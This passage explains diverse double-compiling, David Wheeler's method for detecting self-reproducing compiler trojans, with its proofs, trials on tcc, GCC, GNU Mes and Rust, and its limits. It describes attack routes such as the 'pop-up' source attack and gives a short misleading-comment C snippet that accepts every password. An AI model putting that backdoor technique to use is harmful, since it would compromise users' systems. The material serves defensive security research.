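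Goerigk and Langmaack saw that the compiler's own source code would be an ideal test case, because it is one of the programs the trojan has to mistranslate. But the tester would need to compare the result with an executable that someone had already verified, and they doubted that anyone had ever verified a compiler's executable in this sense.

The auditor could try to make a clean copy by compiling the clean source code with a different compiler. The new file would probably not contain the trojan, but it would almost certainly differ from the old file even if the old file had no trojan either. She therefore could not tell from the difference alone whether the old file had one.

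## How diverse double-compiling works

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) solves the auditor's problem by using the file from the second compiler to compile the source code again. If the suspect compiler has no trojan, the resulting file should match the suspect compiler bit for bit.

### From removing trojans to detecting them

According to Wheeler, Draper suggested in 1984, the year Thompson's lecture was printed, that users could remove a trojan from their compiler by compiling twice. They would first either compile the source code with a different compiler or compile a "paraphrase" of it, reworded so that the trojan would not recognise it. They would then use the resulting compiler to compile the original source code. McDermott added in 1988 that the alternative compiler could have fewer functions than the original, or could contain a lot of code unrelated to compiling.

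These methods can remove a trojan but not detect one. Every user who wants this protection has to rebuild the compiler before using it, and if the second compiler is itself corrupted, the user may unknowingly replace a clean compiler with a corrupted one.

Henry Spencer, a Unix programmer, proposed a way to detect the trojan in *Re: LWN - The Trojan Horse* (1998), a short posting to a mailing list on open-source software. He suggested compiling the compiler's source code both with itself and with a different compiler. He likened the two resulting compilers to machines that different manufacturers had built from the same blueprints and painted different colours. The two compilers can't be compared directly, but they should do the same work, so Spencer proposed using each to compile the source code again and comparing the outputs, which should be identical.

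Spencer had adapted the idea from an exercise for finding compiler defects that McKeeman and colleagues published in 1970. He did not pursue it, and had forgotten it by the time Wheeler took it up. Wheeler credits Lee (2000) and Luzar (2003) with describing much the same two compilations in the meantime, but neither noted that the result should match the original exactly.

In 2005 Wheeler named the method and published the first detailed description of it, which covered compilers that had compiled their own source code. His 2009 dissertation extended the method to compilers built by a different compiler and added formal proofs and further trials.

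The exact match matters because any computer can check whether two files contain the same bits, so nobody has to judge whether two different executables behave alike. It also lets the auditor check the copy of the compiler that people already use. Those users don't have to rebuild it or even receive its source code. Other auditors can repeat the check later with other compilers.

### The procedure

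Wheeler calls the compiler that built the suspect compiler its parent. The parent may be a different compiler, an older version, or the same version compiled with different settings.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $c_A$ | The executable of the suspect compiler |
| $s_A$ | The source code that $c_A$ supposedly came from |
| $c_P$ | The executable of the parent, which supposedly compiled $s_A$ to make $c_A$ |
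| $s_P$ | The source code that $c_P$ supposedly came from |
| $c_T$ | The executable of the trusted compiler |

As before, $c(s, b)$ is the result of compiling source code $s$ with compiler $b$. The auditor first compiles the parent's source code with the trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the suspect compiler's source code:

$$\text{stage1} = c(s_P, c_T), \qquad \text{stage2} = c(s_A, \text{stage1}).$$

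The test is whether $\text{stage2} = c_A$, bit for bit. If the suspect compiler's claimed history is true, then $c_A = c(s_A, c_P)$, so she is comparing

$$c(s_A, c(s_P, c_T)) \quad \text{with} \quad c(s_A, c_P).$$

Stage2 and $c_A$ are both compiled from the same source code, $s_A$, and differ only in the compiler used. Stage2 is produced by the trusted compiler's translation of $s_P$, while $c_A$ is produced by the parent's existing executable, $c_P$. The auditor doesn't need to run $c_A$ or $c_P$ to make stage2, so a trojan in either of them cannot interfere unless it has also corrupted the machine she is using.

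Suppose a project used version 2 of its compiler to build version 3. To check version 3, the auditor compiles version 2's source code with the trusted compiler and uses the result to compile version 3's source code. To know that version 3 is harmless, she also has to read both versions' source code, though she can save time by reading one and then the differences.

If the project compiled the new version again with itself before releasing it, $s_P$ and $s_A$ are the same, and she has only one set of source code to read. The general form is still useful for pairs of compilers that build each other, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java.

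Wheeler recommends that the auditor try to repeat the original build before starting DDC. She compiles $s_A$ with $c_P$ and checks that she gets $c_A$. A compiler with a trojan can pass this check, but if the check fails, she is missing something, perhaps a setting or the exact version of a library, that would also spoil the DDC result. Wheeler found that such failures were common, because many organisations do not record everything needed to repeat a build.

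Wheeler calls a compiler trusted if there is justified confidence that it contains no trigger or payload affecting this check. It can still be slow, produce slow programs, or contain bugs that do not affect how it compiles $s_P$. Spencer pointed out that it could even be an interpreter, which runs a program directly from its source code.

### Why one compilation is not enough

Stage1 and $c_A$ usually differ even when nobody has tampered with anything, because different compilers translated them. The second compilation removes this difference.

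Suppose a compiler has to translate an instruction to double a number. The suspect compiler's source code, $s_A$, specifies shifting the number's binary digits one place to the left. The trusted compiler adds the number to itself. Both methods are correct. Suppose also that the suspect compiler was built from $s_A$, and that $s_A$ doubles a number somewhere.

When the trusted compiler translates $s_A$, it uses an addition at that point, so stage1 differs from $c_A$, which has a shift there. But stage1 is a translation of $s_A$, so it translates other programs by the rule in $s_A$, which is to use a shift. When stage1 compiles $s_A$, it therefore puts a shift at that point in stage2, as in $c_A$. The way the trusted compiler generates code affects which instructions stage1 runs, but not the output stage1 produces.

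A third compilation would add nothing here. It would only complete the bootstrap test, and its output should be identical to stage2.

DDC therefore does not require two different compilers to produce the same executable. People misunderstand this so often that Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, lists it first among the misconceptions he tries to correct. Like the two different executables that both print 4, stage1 and $c_P$ can differ but should produce the same output, which in DDC is the file each produces when it compiles $s_A$.

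It even helps if the trusted compiler produces code for a different kind of processor. Stage1 then runs on that processor and writes an executable for the one that $c_A$ runs on. A misprint in the 2005 paper could cause confusion here, because it requires $c(s_A, c_T)$, which is stage1, to be identical to $c_A$. Wheeler's page corrects this to $c(s_A, c_A)$, the result of the suspect compiler compiling its own source.

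### A match implies correspondence

Wheeler gives three proofs in formal logic. The program Prover9 found each proof from his premises, and a separate program checked every step. He used a third program to confirm that the premises are consistent, because anything follows from contradictory premises. There is little reason to doubt the logic, so the value of the proofs depends on whether the premises are true for a particular use of diverse double-compiling.

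The main proof shows that if stage2 and $c_A$ are identical, then $c_A$ corresponds to $s_A$. It has these premises:

- The trusted compiler translates $s_P$ accurately.
- $s_P$ specifies a compiler that, if somebody translates it accurately, will translate $s_A$ accurately.
- An accurate translation of source code corresponds to that source code.
- The auditor produced stage1 and stage2 by the two compilations described above.

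Since the trusted compiler translates $s_P$ accurately, stage1 translates $s_A$ accurately. Stage2 is the result of that translation, so it corresponds to $s_A$. If $c_A$ is bit-for-bit identical to stage2, $c_A$ corresponds to $s_A$ too.

None of these premises concerns how $c_A$ was made, so if it matches stage2, it doesn't matter whether it came from a stranger or from a compiler that corrupts some of its output at random. The auditor does need an unaltered copy of $c_A$ and a trustworthy program to compare it with stage2, because a corrupted comparison program could report a match between two different files.

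The premise about the trusted compiler covers only one program, $s_P$, so the compiler could contain a trojan aimed at some other program and still satisfy the premise. It also needs to support only the language features that $s_P$ uses. If those include an unofficial extension to the language, the trusted compiler has to treat that extension in the same way.

A mismatch with stage2 does not prove that a compiler fails to correspond to its source code. If somebody adds a few unused bytes to the end of a clean compiler, or inserts instructions that do nothing, it will still correspond to its source but will no longer match stage2. The same is true if somebody built $c_A$ with a different good compiler from the one named in its records.

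### When a clean compiler will match

A test that clean compilers usually failed would be of little use, even if passing it proved a great deal. Wheeler's second proof therefore shows that stage2 and $c_A$ must be identical when the following premises are true:

- The trusted compiler translates $s_P$ accurately, and accurate translations correspond to their source code, as in the main proof.
- The parent's executable, $c_P$, corresponds to $s_P$.
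- $c_A$ really is the result of compiling $s_A$ with $c_P$, and stage1 and stage2 are the results of the auditor's compilations.
- The compiler that $s_P$ specifies is deterministic and portable when it compiles $s_A$. This means that every correct translation of it produces the same output each time, on any of the machines involved.

Two further definitions connect these premises. Under one, compiling means running a compiler on source code and keeping the executable it produces, while discarding warnings and allowing for differences in how machines store text. Under the other, if source code is "deterministic and portable" for a given input, any two executables that correspond to that source code will produce the same output from that input.

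The proof then follows the example of the two programs that print 4. Stage1 corresponds to $s_P$ because the trusted compiler translated $s_P$ accurately, and $c_P$ corresponds to $s_P$ by assumption. They are two executables of the same program, so they must produce the same output when given the same input, $s_A$. Stage1 produces stage2 and $c_P$ produces $c_A$, so stage2 and $c_A$ are identical.

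Whether a program is portable can depend on its input. Wheeler gives the example of a small C program that reads a number, adds one and prints the result. Every correct translation prints 6 if the user types 5, but two correct translations may print different answers if the user types 2147483648, because the C standard only guarantees that this type of number can hold 16-bit values. The only input that matters in DDC is $s_A$, so $s_P$ can contain code that behaves unpredictably when compiling other programs.

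A compiler can be nondeterministic in several ways. It might use random numbers to choose between equally good translations, or record the time of compilation in its output. Some Java compilers sort parts of their output by memory addresses, which can change from one run to the next. Developers can often prevent these variations, for example by fixing the random seed, and many already do because nondeterministic compilers are hard to test. The trusted compiler can be nondeterministic, because variation in how it translates $s_P$ affects stage1's code but not its behavior.

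This second proof doesn't assume that $s_P$ specifies a good compiler. If $s_P$ contains a bug that mistranslates part of $s_A$, then $c_P$ and stage1 make the same mistake, and $c_A$ and stage2 still match. In that case a premise of the main proof is false, and the match does not show that $c_A$ corresponds to $s_A$. However, the mistake is in source code that the auditor can read.

### Establishing that the parent is clean

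Wheeler's third proof derives the assumption that $c_P$ corresponds to $s_P$ from two premises about an earlier compiler, which he calls the grandparent. If somebody produced $c_P$ by compiling $s_P$ with the grandparent, and the grandparent translates $s_P$ accurately, then $c_P$ corresponds to $s_P$. This addresses the possible objection that the assumption takes for granted what an auditor wants to know.

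This moves the question back one generation, to a compiler the auditor may know more about. Wheeler keeps it separate because some compilers have no grandparent. For example, a programmer might have translated $s_P$ into an executable by hand, and the auditor would then need another reason to believe the translation was accurate.

DDC isn't circular, because the main proof, which allows the auditor to rely on a match, requires no assumptions about the parent or grandparent. Those assumptions are needed only to predict that a compiler with a clean history will pass. If the grandparent had a trojan and passed it to $c_P$, that prediction no longer applies, and the auditor should hope to see a mismatch.

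### The four cases

Suppose the suspect compiler was built from its own clean source code, so that $s_P = s_A$, and that the compiler is deterministic and free of relevant bugs. A trojan that recognises $s_A$ and inserts itself may be present in the suspect compiler, the trusted compiler, both, or neither.

| Suspect compiler, $c_A$ | Trusted compiler, $c_T$ | Stage1 | Stage2 | Comparison of stage2 with $c_A$ |
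|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean | Match |
| Contains the trojan | Clean | Clean | Clean | Mismatch |
| Clean | Contains the trojan | Contains the trojan | Contains the trojan | Mismatch |
| Contains the trojan | Contains the trojan | Contains the trojan | Contains the trojan | Match |

When only the suspect compiler contains the trojan, DDC produces the clean copy the auditor lacked. If Russ Cox had applied DDC to Thompson's altered compiler, with an unrelated clean C compiler as $c_T$, stage2 should have been the clean executable, which is easy to tell from the altered one because it is shorter.

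When both compilers contain the trojan, stage2 matches $c_A$ and the auditor wrongly concludes that $c_A$ is clean. A compiler with the trojan compiles the clean source code as if it were $t$, the version with the trojan added. The trusted compiler therefore produces a stage1 that is a translation of $t$, and stage1 also compiles the clean source code as if it were $t$. Stage2 and $c_A$ are then the same executable of $t$. This does not contradict the main proof, which assumes that the trusted compiler translates $s_P$ accurately. A compiler that adds a trojan to $s_P$ does not meet that assumption.

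Cox points out in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* that the auditor doesn't need to know which compiler to suspect. A match means that either both are clean or both have the same backdoor. If different people wrote the two compilers independently, a shared backdoor is much less likely than a backdoor in one of them.

In the comments on *Countering the trusting trust attack* (2010), an article on the Linux news site LWN, a reader objected that a match could not show whether the original executable was clean, and that only a mismatch would be informative because it would positively identify a corrupted compiler. The table supports the first claim, since a match by itself is compatible with two clean compilers or two corrupted ones. The auditor needs independent grounds for ruling out the second possibility. Wheeler replied in the same discussion that a malicious compiler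 needs triggers and payloads to corrupt its output, so the auditor can look for a compiler without the relevant ones.

An auditor cannot tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. A mismatch occurs when only one of the two compilers contains the trojan, whether that is the suspect compiler or the trusted one. It can also occur when both are clean, if one of the table's assumptions is false. For instance, the compiler might have recorded the time in its output, or the auditor might have the wrong version of the source code. A bug in either compiler can also cause a mismatch, and harmless faults did so in Wheeler's first trial.

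Spencer wrote that any difference would indicate "either a major bug somewhere, or an infection in one of the original compilers." Wheeler's conclusion is more cautious and easier to defend. A mismatch shows that at least one premise of the second proof is false, but not which one. The auditor then has to look for the cause, and can start by comparing stage2 with the suspect file. She can also try another trusted compiler. If several unrelated compilers lead to the same stage2, a fault in one of them can no longer explain the mismatch, but a missing build setting still could.

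### Why not always use the trusted compiler?

An auditor who trusts $c_T$ may still not want to use it for everything instead of doing the comparison, partly because a compiler can be good enough for this check but useless for everyday work. It may produce slow programs, lack features that other projects need, or have an unsuitable licence. A simple compiler with few optimisations is easier to verify, but its simplicity can also make it a poor replacement for the compiler being checked.

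These practical objections do not apply to stage2, which is the everyday compiler, built starting from $c_T$. She could install stage2 without comparing it with $c_A$, much as Draper and McDermott recommended. If the trusted compiler is clean, this is safe whatever $c_A$ contained.

She may be wrong to trust $c_T$. If $c_T$ contains the trojan, stage2 will too, and she may have replaced a clean compiler with a corrupted one. An auditor who requires a match before installing anything would see a mismatch in that case and stop. The comparison fails to protect her only if both compilers contain the same trojan.

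Suppose, purely for illustration, that each compiler has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a trojan that affects this check, and that the two chances are independent. If the auditor installs stage2 without comparing it, she has a 1 in 100 chance of installing a trojan. The chance that both compilers contain one is

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000},$$

and even then the comparison would produce a match only if the two trojans had the same effect. The calculation depends heavily on independence, which would fail if, for example, one compiler had been used to build the other.

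Using $c_T$ to build every new version would also make it the obvious target. Wheeler points out that its owners would have to protect it perfectly, because an attacker who altered it once could corrupt every compiler they built afterwards. With DDC, the attacker has to alter both the compiler that people use and every compiler later used to check it. The defender can choose those compilers after the attack, and can include an unreleased one.

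## What happened when diverse double-compiling was tried

No one is publicly known to have carried out DDC before 2005. GCC programmers had discussed the idea in 2004, and one wrote, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Wheeler then tried it, first on a small C compiler and later on two Lisp compilers and GCC.

### A small C compiler

Wheeler started with tcc, the Tiny C Compiler, which Fabrice Bellard had developed from his winning entry in a 2002 contest for obscure C programs. It was small and fast, and its source code was public. Wheeler made an executable he had good reason to think was clean. He compiled version 0.9.20 with GCC, then worked up through version 0.9.21 to 0.9.22, using each version to compile itself. He then took the position of a user who had only the executable and source code of version 0.9.22 and wanted to know whether they matched.

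GCC was also the trusted compiler in this trial. That would have been a poor choice in a real audit, because GCC had started the line of compilers under test, but Wheeler only wanted to find out whether a clean compiler would pass.

At first, stage2 did not match tcc, even though tcc could reproduce itself from its own source code. Wheeler had already avoided one harmless difference. The archive file that holds tcc's supporting library records when each part was compiled, so he compared the files that go into the archive, which contain no timestamps. After much effort, he traced the remaining differences to two faults in tcc.

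The first fault concerned small numbers. The x86 processor can store a number between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four. To check whether a number fits, tcc takes its last eight bits, expands them to 32 bits, and compares the result with the original. For example, −36 is `ffffffdc` in hexadecimal, and its last eight bits are `dc`. Expanding a negative number correctly fills the new places with ones (sign extension), which gives `ffffffdc` again. But when tcc 0.9.22 compiled its own source code, it mistranslated this step, and the resulting compiler filled the places with zeros, giving `000000dc`, or 220. It therefore treated −36 as too big for one byte and used a six-byte instruction instead of a three-byte one. GCC translated the step correctly, so stage1 used the three-byte instruction. Both instructions have the same effect, but the files containing them differ.

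The second fault was in how tcc stored the number 0.0 in one of C's floating-point formats. The format uses 10 bytes, but tcc reserved 12 and never set the last two, so they held whatever was already in memory. The copy of tcc compiled by GCC wrote eleven zero bytes and then `c9`, while the copy compiled by tcc wrote twelve zero bytes. No program reads the extra two bytes.

Each fault made one of the premises in Wheeler's proofs false. The first caused the grandparent compiler to translate the source code inaccurately, and the second made the compiler's output depend on more than its input. Wheeler changed tcc's source code slightly to avoid both faults, and then every file he compared matched exactly. The list of known problems that came with tcc already included the first fault.

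He also examined the original, unpatched version. He treated it as a successor to the patched one, read the few differing lines to confirm that they contained no trigger or payload, and compiled it with the patched compiler. This took one more compilation than usual because the sign-extension fault changed how the new compiler translated its own code.

### A compiler with a known trojan

To test whether DDC would catch a corrupted compiler, Wheeler used two compilers that Goerigk had written, one correct and one with a trojan. He converted them from the language of the ACL2 proof checker to Common Lisp, which many more compilers support, and used the Common Lisp compiler GNU CLISP as the trusted compiler.

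As expected, both passed the bootstrap test and translated a small test program correctly, but they produced different results for the login program.

Stage2 matched the correct compiler exactly and did not match the corrupted one. Wheeler then ran a standard file-comparison tool, which showed that the corrupted compiler compared its input with the text of a login program and inserted extra code if it found a match, behavior that has no legitimate purpose in a compiler.

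The trial confirms that DDC can detect a compiler that passes the older checks. The case was easy to diagnose, though, because these compilers produce code for a simulated machine in Lisp's own notation of words and brackets, which made the listing readable. There were also no harmless differences that could have obscured the trojan.

### GCC and the compiler shipped with Fedora

GCC was a much harder test because it is large and many people depend on it. Aaron Hatcher, a colleague of Wheeler's, first tried to apply DDC to versions of GCC that came with Fedora, a widely used edition of Linux. He could not make a meaningful comparison because the Fedora project had not recorded everything needed to reproduce the executable. Some builds depended on software that Fedora did not distribute. Jakub Jelinek of Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, later tried to supply the missing information, but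 the attempts still failed. According to Wheeler, organisations rarely need this information because they usually keep the files they have built.

Wheeler therefore made a new GCC executable for the trial and recorded how he did it. He chose Intel's C compiler, icc 11.0, as the trusted compiler. Intel's compiler is proprietary, and copying GCC's code into it would have breached GCC's licence, so the two compilers probably shared little code. To subvert both, an attacker would have had to get into two organisations and write a different trojan for each compiler.

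Wheeler had to search for a version of GCC that both compilers could compile. Intel's compiler rejected the source code of versions 3.4.4, 4.0.4 and 4.1.2, and the GCC already installed on his machine could not compile version 3.1.1. He settled on version 3.0.4 and checked only its C compiler, not the assembler or linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished executable.

Two obstacles were easy to fix once he understood them. The build used an outdated form of a common Unix command, which he fixed with a setting. It also wrote the full name of the working directory into the compiler's executable, so both builds had to run in a directory with the same name. Stage2 still did not match after he made these changes.

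The last cause took a very long time to find. The build did not recompile a library called libiberty at each stage, although according to GCC's documentation it recompiles everything. The program that manages the build skipped libiberty because the compiled library was newer than its source code. The new GCC had therefore translated most of the finished compiler, but whichever compiler started the build had translated libiberty. That was an older executable of GCC in one build and Intel's compiler in the other, so the two files had to differ.

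Wheeler changed the build instructions so that the new compiler also recompiled the library, then repeated both builds. This time the results were bit-for-bit identical. This is good evidence that DDC can work on a large compiler, but it provides no evidence about any copy of GCC that people were using, because Wheeler built the copy he tested and had to alter the standard build to get a match.

### GNU Mes

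The first public use of DDC by other people that Wheeler knows of came ten years after his dissertation. It tested GNU Mes, a small C compiler intended as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source code. At a meeting in Marrakesh in December 2019, developers from GNU Guix, Nix and Debian compiled Mes with three different major versions of GCC, then used each resulting compiler to compile Mes again. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019) reports that all three ended up with the same file, and that later work with tcc produced that file too.

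Wheeler welcomed this on his web page about DDC but thought it increased confidence only somewhat. Three of the four trusted compilers were versions of GCC, and the systems they ran on shared many components, including the Linux kernel. The developers agreed, and Vagrant Cascadian, who works on Debian, replied to him that they needed more variety in both compilers and operating systems (*GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!*, 2020). The original announcement had mentioned plans to use Clang and Microsoft's C compiler, but there is no published result from either. In *GNU Mes 0.25 released*, a later discussion on the same mailing list, Cascadian still looked forward "with a long view" to a system build process that included DDC as a routine step.

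### Rust

Applying DDC to Rust's official compiler, rustc, requires a second compiler that can compile rustc's source code. A programmer who uses the name thepowersgang began writing one, called mrustc, in 2014. It translates Rust into C, which an ordinary C compiler then compiles. It assumes its input is valid and has "terrible error messages", according to its documentation, *Mutabah's Rust Compiler*, but these don't prevent its use for DDC. By 2025 it could compile five versions of rustc, the latest being 1.74.0.

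The documentation reports successful tests of rustc built this way, but adds that the result for version 1.19.0 is not fully repeatable. In an earlier edition of *Mutabah's Rust Compiler*, thepowersgang described that version as "validated once".

Google's Android project used mrustc to produce its own copy of rustc 1.34.2 and published the procedure. The Android script compiles rustc 1.20 twice, once with the official executable of version 1.19 and once with a copy of version 1.19 that mrustc compiled. It runs both builds in a directory of the same name and lists any differences between the results. If there are none, the official 1.19 executable did not insert a trojan into 1.20, provided that mrustc and the tools around it are clean. Both builds use one of those tools, a copy of the C compiler Clang, so the comparison could not reveal a trojan in it.

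This comparison does not check the executable of version 1.20 that the Rust project released, or any later release. *Bootstrapping rustc from source*, a separate project, is meant to make that possible. It starts from mrustc and builds successive versions of rustc up to a recent one, with the network disconnected. Reaching version 1.40 takes 120 gigabytes of disk space. The project's developer reported in *Compile rustc entirely from sources, no binaries*, a Rust forum discussion, that the results did not yet match the official releases, and hoped they would once the Rust project had made its builds more repeatable.

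Another programmer, rlee287 (2022), set out in *rustc build comparison notes* to check rustc 1.54.0 against mrustc. rlee287 first built rustc in the ordinary way and compared the compilers from the second and third stages, which should have been identical. The main executable matched, but one library differed. Its machine code was the same, but the descriptive data stored beside the code contained the names of directories used during the build. rlee287 removed those names on the fourth attempt. The notes end with the comparison against mrustc still to be done.

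People sometimes claim more than this. In *Pre-PEP*, a discussion about using Rust in the standard version of Python, one participant wrote that building rustc from mrustc gives the same result as building it from the official line of compilers, and that this proves the trojan is absent. The results probably do match for particular versions built side by side, but the published work does not show a match for the official compiler that most Rust programmers download.

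### Has DDC ever exposed a real trojan?

DDC is not known to have exposed a trojan in a compiler that people were using. Wheeler's page covers work as recent as January 2026 and mentions no such case. However, DDC has caught trojans that researchers planted. Besides Goerigk's compiler, Wheeler lists a 2018 thesis by Yrjan Skrimstad at the University of Oslo, who put a self-reproducing trojan into the Go compiler and detected it with DDC, using three compilers as starting points. He also lists a 2023 thesis by Niklas Rosencrantz, who staged both an attack of this kind on Bitcoin software and the defence against it.

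The page does mention one apparent trojan found by other means. Mike Stute, answering an online question about programmers' worst nightmares, described spending 15 days on a program that kept changing back after he edited it. He eventually realised that the compiler was responsible. Rebuilding the compiler from source did not help, because a former graduate student had made it reinsert the changes, along with a backdoor in the login program. The story rests on Stute's account, but the details closely match Thompson's design.

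Attackers have tampered with programming tools in circulation. In 2015 security firms found malicious code in hundreds of iPhone apps and traced it to a counterfeit copy of Apple's development software that the apps' makers had installed. One firm later put the number of affected apps above 4,000. Nobody needed DDC to detect the tampering, because the altered apps were already misbehaving.

We can infer little about how common compiler trojans are from the lack of discoveries. Hardly anyone has completed DDC on a compiler executable, other than Mes, that other people rely on, so there have been few chances to detect a trojan in the others.

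### The cost of explaining a mismatch

In trials of compilers that nobody had deliberately corrupted, every mismatch that someone explained had an innocent cause. An auditor who finds a mismatch should therefore expect a fault or a missing build detail, but she still has to trace the difference to its source.

How much work that takes depends mostly on the compiler and its build records. For Goerigk's compilers, one listing was enough. For GCC, Wheeler had to work backwards through the machine code of a very large program to find a library that the build had skipped, even though he had made both executables himself and could repeat either build. An outsider checking a released compiler has neither advantage. With Fedora's GCC, a Red Hat engineer's help was not enough to get even a fair comparison.

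Developers can do much of this work in advance, and it has benefits besides security. Christophe Rhodes worked for years to make Steel Bank Common Lisp, another self-hosting compiler, come out the same whichever Lisp compiler built it. His main aim was to find bugs. According to Wheeler's summary, the causes of differences that he and others removed included lists whose order the language doesn't specify, sorting methods that order equal items differently, and uninitialized arrays. Removing these differences makes a new one stand out, whereas people who are used to harmless mismatches may not investigate one caused by an attacker.

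The Android instructions for building rustc show how this can happen. If the final comparison reveals a difference, they say to delete all the generated files and try again. Retrying is sensible for a build known to vary between runs, but a trojan would normally cause the same difference every time, and the instructions don't cover a difference that persists.

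## What a match between two compilations proves

If stage2 and the suspect executable are identical, and the premises of Wheeler's main proof are true, the suspect executable corresponds to its source code. This conclusion covers only the file that was checked. Somebody could still distribute a corrupted executable and cite the genuine one's successful check, so Wheeler recommends publishing cryptographic hashes of the executable and the source code with the result. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash.

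A match does not show that the source code is harmless. The hidden account in InterBase would have passed any test of whether the binary corresponded to its source, because Borland's source code contained the account.

### Source code written to mislead

Someone still has to read the source code, and an attacker can write it so that a careful reader misunderstands it. Wheeler calls this maliciously misleading code. Programmers even compete at writing it, for example in the Underhanded C Contest. Here is a simple case in C:

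```
ok = 1;
/* reject a wrong password
if (strcmp(typed, stored) != 0) ok = 0;
/* then log the user in */
```

The code accepts every password because the test on the third line, which appears to reject wrong ones, is inside a comment. A C compiler ignores everything between `/*` and the next `*/`, and the first `*/` comes at the end of the fourth line.

An editor that shows comments in a different colour would expose this trick. Wheeler suggests similar defences against other tricks, such as automatically reformatting the code before reading it, training reviewers to spot common mistakes, and using languages that rule out some of those mistakes. He also suggests defenders keep some of their checking tools private, so that attackers cannot test their code against them.

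Wheeler argues that a compiler trojan is harder to pass off as a mistake than a single wrong operator, because writing the trojan takes some subtle programming. But an attacker who can mislead reviewers may not need a compiler trojan. A small flaw in the login program's source code would let him in, and DDC would find no mismatch.

### Harmful code in only one version

An attacker can also rely on reviewers skipping a version. In what Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack, malicious source code appears in one version of the compiler and is removed from the next. Suppose the attacker cannot modify any executables but can break into the project's source repository. He adds a trojan to $s_2$, the source code of version 2, and removes it from $s_3$. The project builds each version with the previous one, as usual.

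The version 2 executable, $v_2$, contains the trojan because its source code does, and it inserts the trojan into the version 3 executable, $v_3$. An auditor who reads $s_1$ and $s_3$, or only the differences between them, finds nothing wrong.

DDC doesn't necessarily help her. Version 2 is the parent of version 3, so she computes

$$\text{stage1} = c(s_2, c_T), \qquad \text{stage2} = c(s_3, \text{stage1}).$$

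The trusted compiler faithfully translates $s_2$, including its trojan. Stage1 then inserts the trojan into stage2, which matches $v_3$. The main proof still stands because it assumes that the parent's source code specifies a compiler that will translate $s_3$ accurately, and $s_2$ does not. She could have discovered this only by reading it.

The result is different if the project compiles version 3 again with itself before releasing it. The parent's source code is then $s_3$, so stage1 and stage2 are both clean, and the released compiler does not match.

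Wheeler's safest remedy is to apply DDC to every release before anyone uses it as a compiler. If that is impractical, he recommends applying DDC at unpredictable times. He also notes that examining every change to the source code can prevent the attack, and this is necessary when each version builds the next. Without it, DDC could confirm that $v_2$ corresponds to $s_2$ and still leave the trojan in place.

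### The operating system, the microcode and the chip

DDC also requires the auditor to trust the second compiler and everything it runs on. In a 2006 article, Schneier asked whether it is "turtles all the way down" if testing one compiler requires another trusted one. Gadi Evron made much the same point to Wheeler on a mailing list in 2009, calling it "an endless process of trust". Wheeler agreed that people must eventually accept some components as trustworthy enough, but denied that this is blind faith, because they have also run a check that increases their confidence.

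The operating system is the first place to look for a remaining trojan. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that a corrupted compiler could build a corrupted operating system and then disappear. The operating system would then alter even a clean compiler each time it loaded one into memory. It could also give the auditor a clean file when she copied the compiler for inspection, and run a different one when she used it. She can avoid this substitution by shutting the machine down and reading its disk from another.

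Wheeler proposes checking the operating system by counting it as part of the compiler. Its source code then becomes part of $s_A$, and the auditor rebuilds everything on a separate trusted system. The proofs allow this, but it is far more work than anything Wheeler tried. In his trial with tcc, he assumed that everything except the compiler and its supporting library was clean, and he listed recompiling a whole operating system as future work.

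The same method can cover microcode, the low-level software that controls how a processor carries out instructions, if the auditor has the microcode's source code.

A corrupted chip is a harder problem, because correspondence only concerns what an executable does on hardware that works correctly. Such a chip could run a clean compiler incorrectly even though the compiler had rightly passed DDC. It could also interfere with the check itself, though the auditor can make that less likely by running the check on a different kind of processor.

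Wheeler considers applying DDC to chips, but that would require a way to decide whether two chips are the same. The comparison might require electron microscopes and electrical tests, and small defects in real chips could look like tampering. The auditor would also need to know what the chip is supposed to look like, but manufacturers may alter a layout during production and forbid the designers by contract to see the changes. Even a successful comparison would cover only the chip she examined, since another from the same batch could be different.

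Wheeler thinks a self-reproducing attack is much less likely in hardware than in software, because a chip performs very simple operations and a trojan in it would have to recognise from those operations that somebody was using the chip to design or make another one. Still, an auditor who doesn't check the chip is assuming that it contains no trojan.

### Corrupting every check in the same way

Wheeler's main reply to the regress is that an attacker has to corrupt each check as well as the original compiler, and in exactly the same way. The attacker usually doesn't know which compiler the auditor will choose, so he has to corrupt many of them, while the auditor only has to protect the one she uses. Auditors may also check these compilers against one another. With ten compilers, each would have to recognise the source code of all ten, so the attacker would have to write 100 combinations and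 keep them working as the compilers change.

This argument is strong when there are many compilers to choose from, but there are often few. Intel's compiler could not compile every version of GCC, and the published attempts at DDC for Rust all rely on mrustc, so an attacker targeting Rust can guess which compiler to corrupt. An auditor can make her choice somewhat harder to guess by adapting an existing compiler or writing a new one and keeping it secret.

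Compilers with different names and authors may also have a common ancestor. Another of Schneier's readers asked what would happen if the same compiler had originally built both the trusted compiler and the suspect one. A trojan in that ancestor could have hidden code in the compiler that later became the trusted one, perhaps in its routines for reading files, to watch for the suspect compiler's source code. Wheeler therefore recommends a trusted compiler that no version of the suspect compiler or its parent has ever compiled. He considers the attack difficult because developers usually stop depending on another compiler early in a project, when an attacker may not have heard of the project. But stopping early gives less protection if the attacker corrupted a compiler that many new projects start from, since he could try to make the trojan recognise new compilers in general.

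A compiler finished long before work began on the suspect one can be a useful check, because it is unlikely to contain a trigger for source code that did not yet exist. The auditor needs an authentic copy, preferably from original discs or from several archives that she can compare. Using a new compiler to check an old one is less convincing, because an attacker could have studied the old one first.

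Shared hardware and operating systems weaken the argument in the same way. Three different compilers running on the same corrupted kernel could all lead to the same corrupted stage2. The GNU Mes trial had this weakness, and Wheeler left a trial on an old operating system and a different type of processor for future work. His reply is sound in principle, but nobody has yet tested a compiler using as much diversity as he recommends.

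### Programs that fail together

A well-known experiment on N-version programming seems to count against relying on independent programs. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently, so that two rarely make a mistake on the same input.

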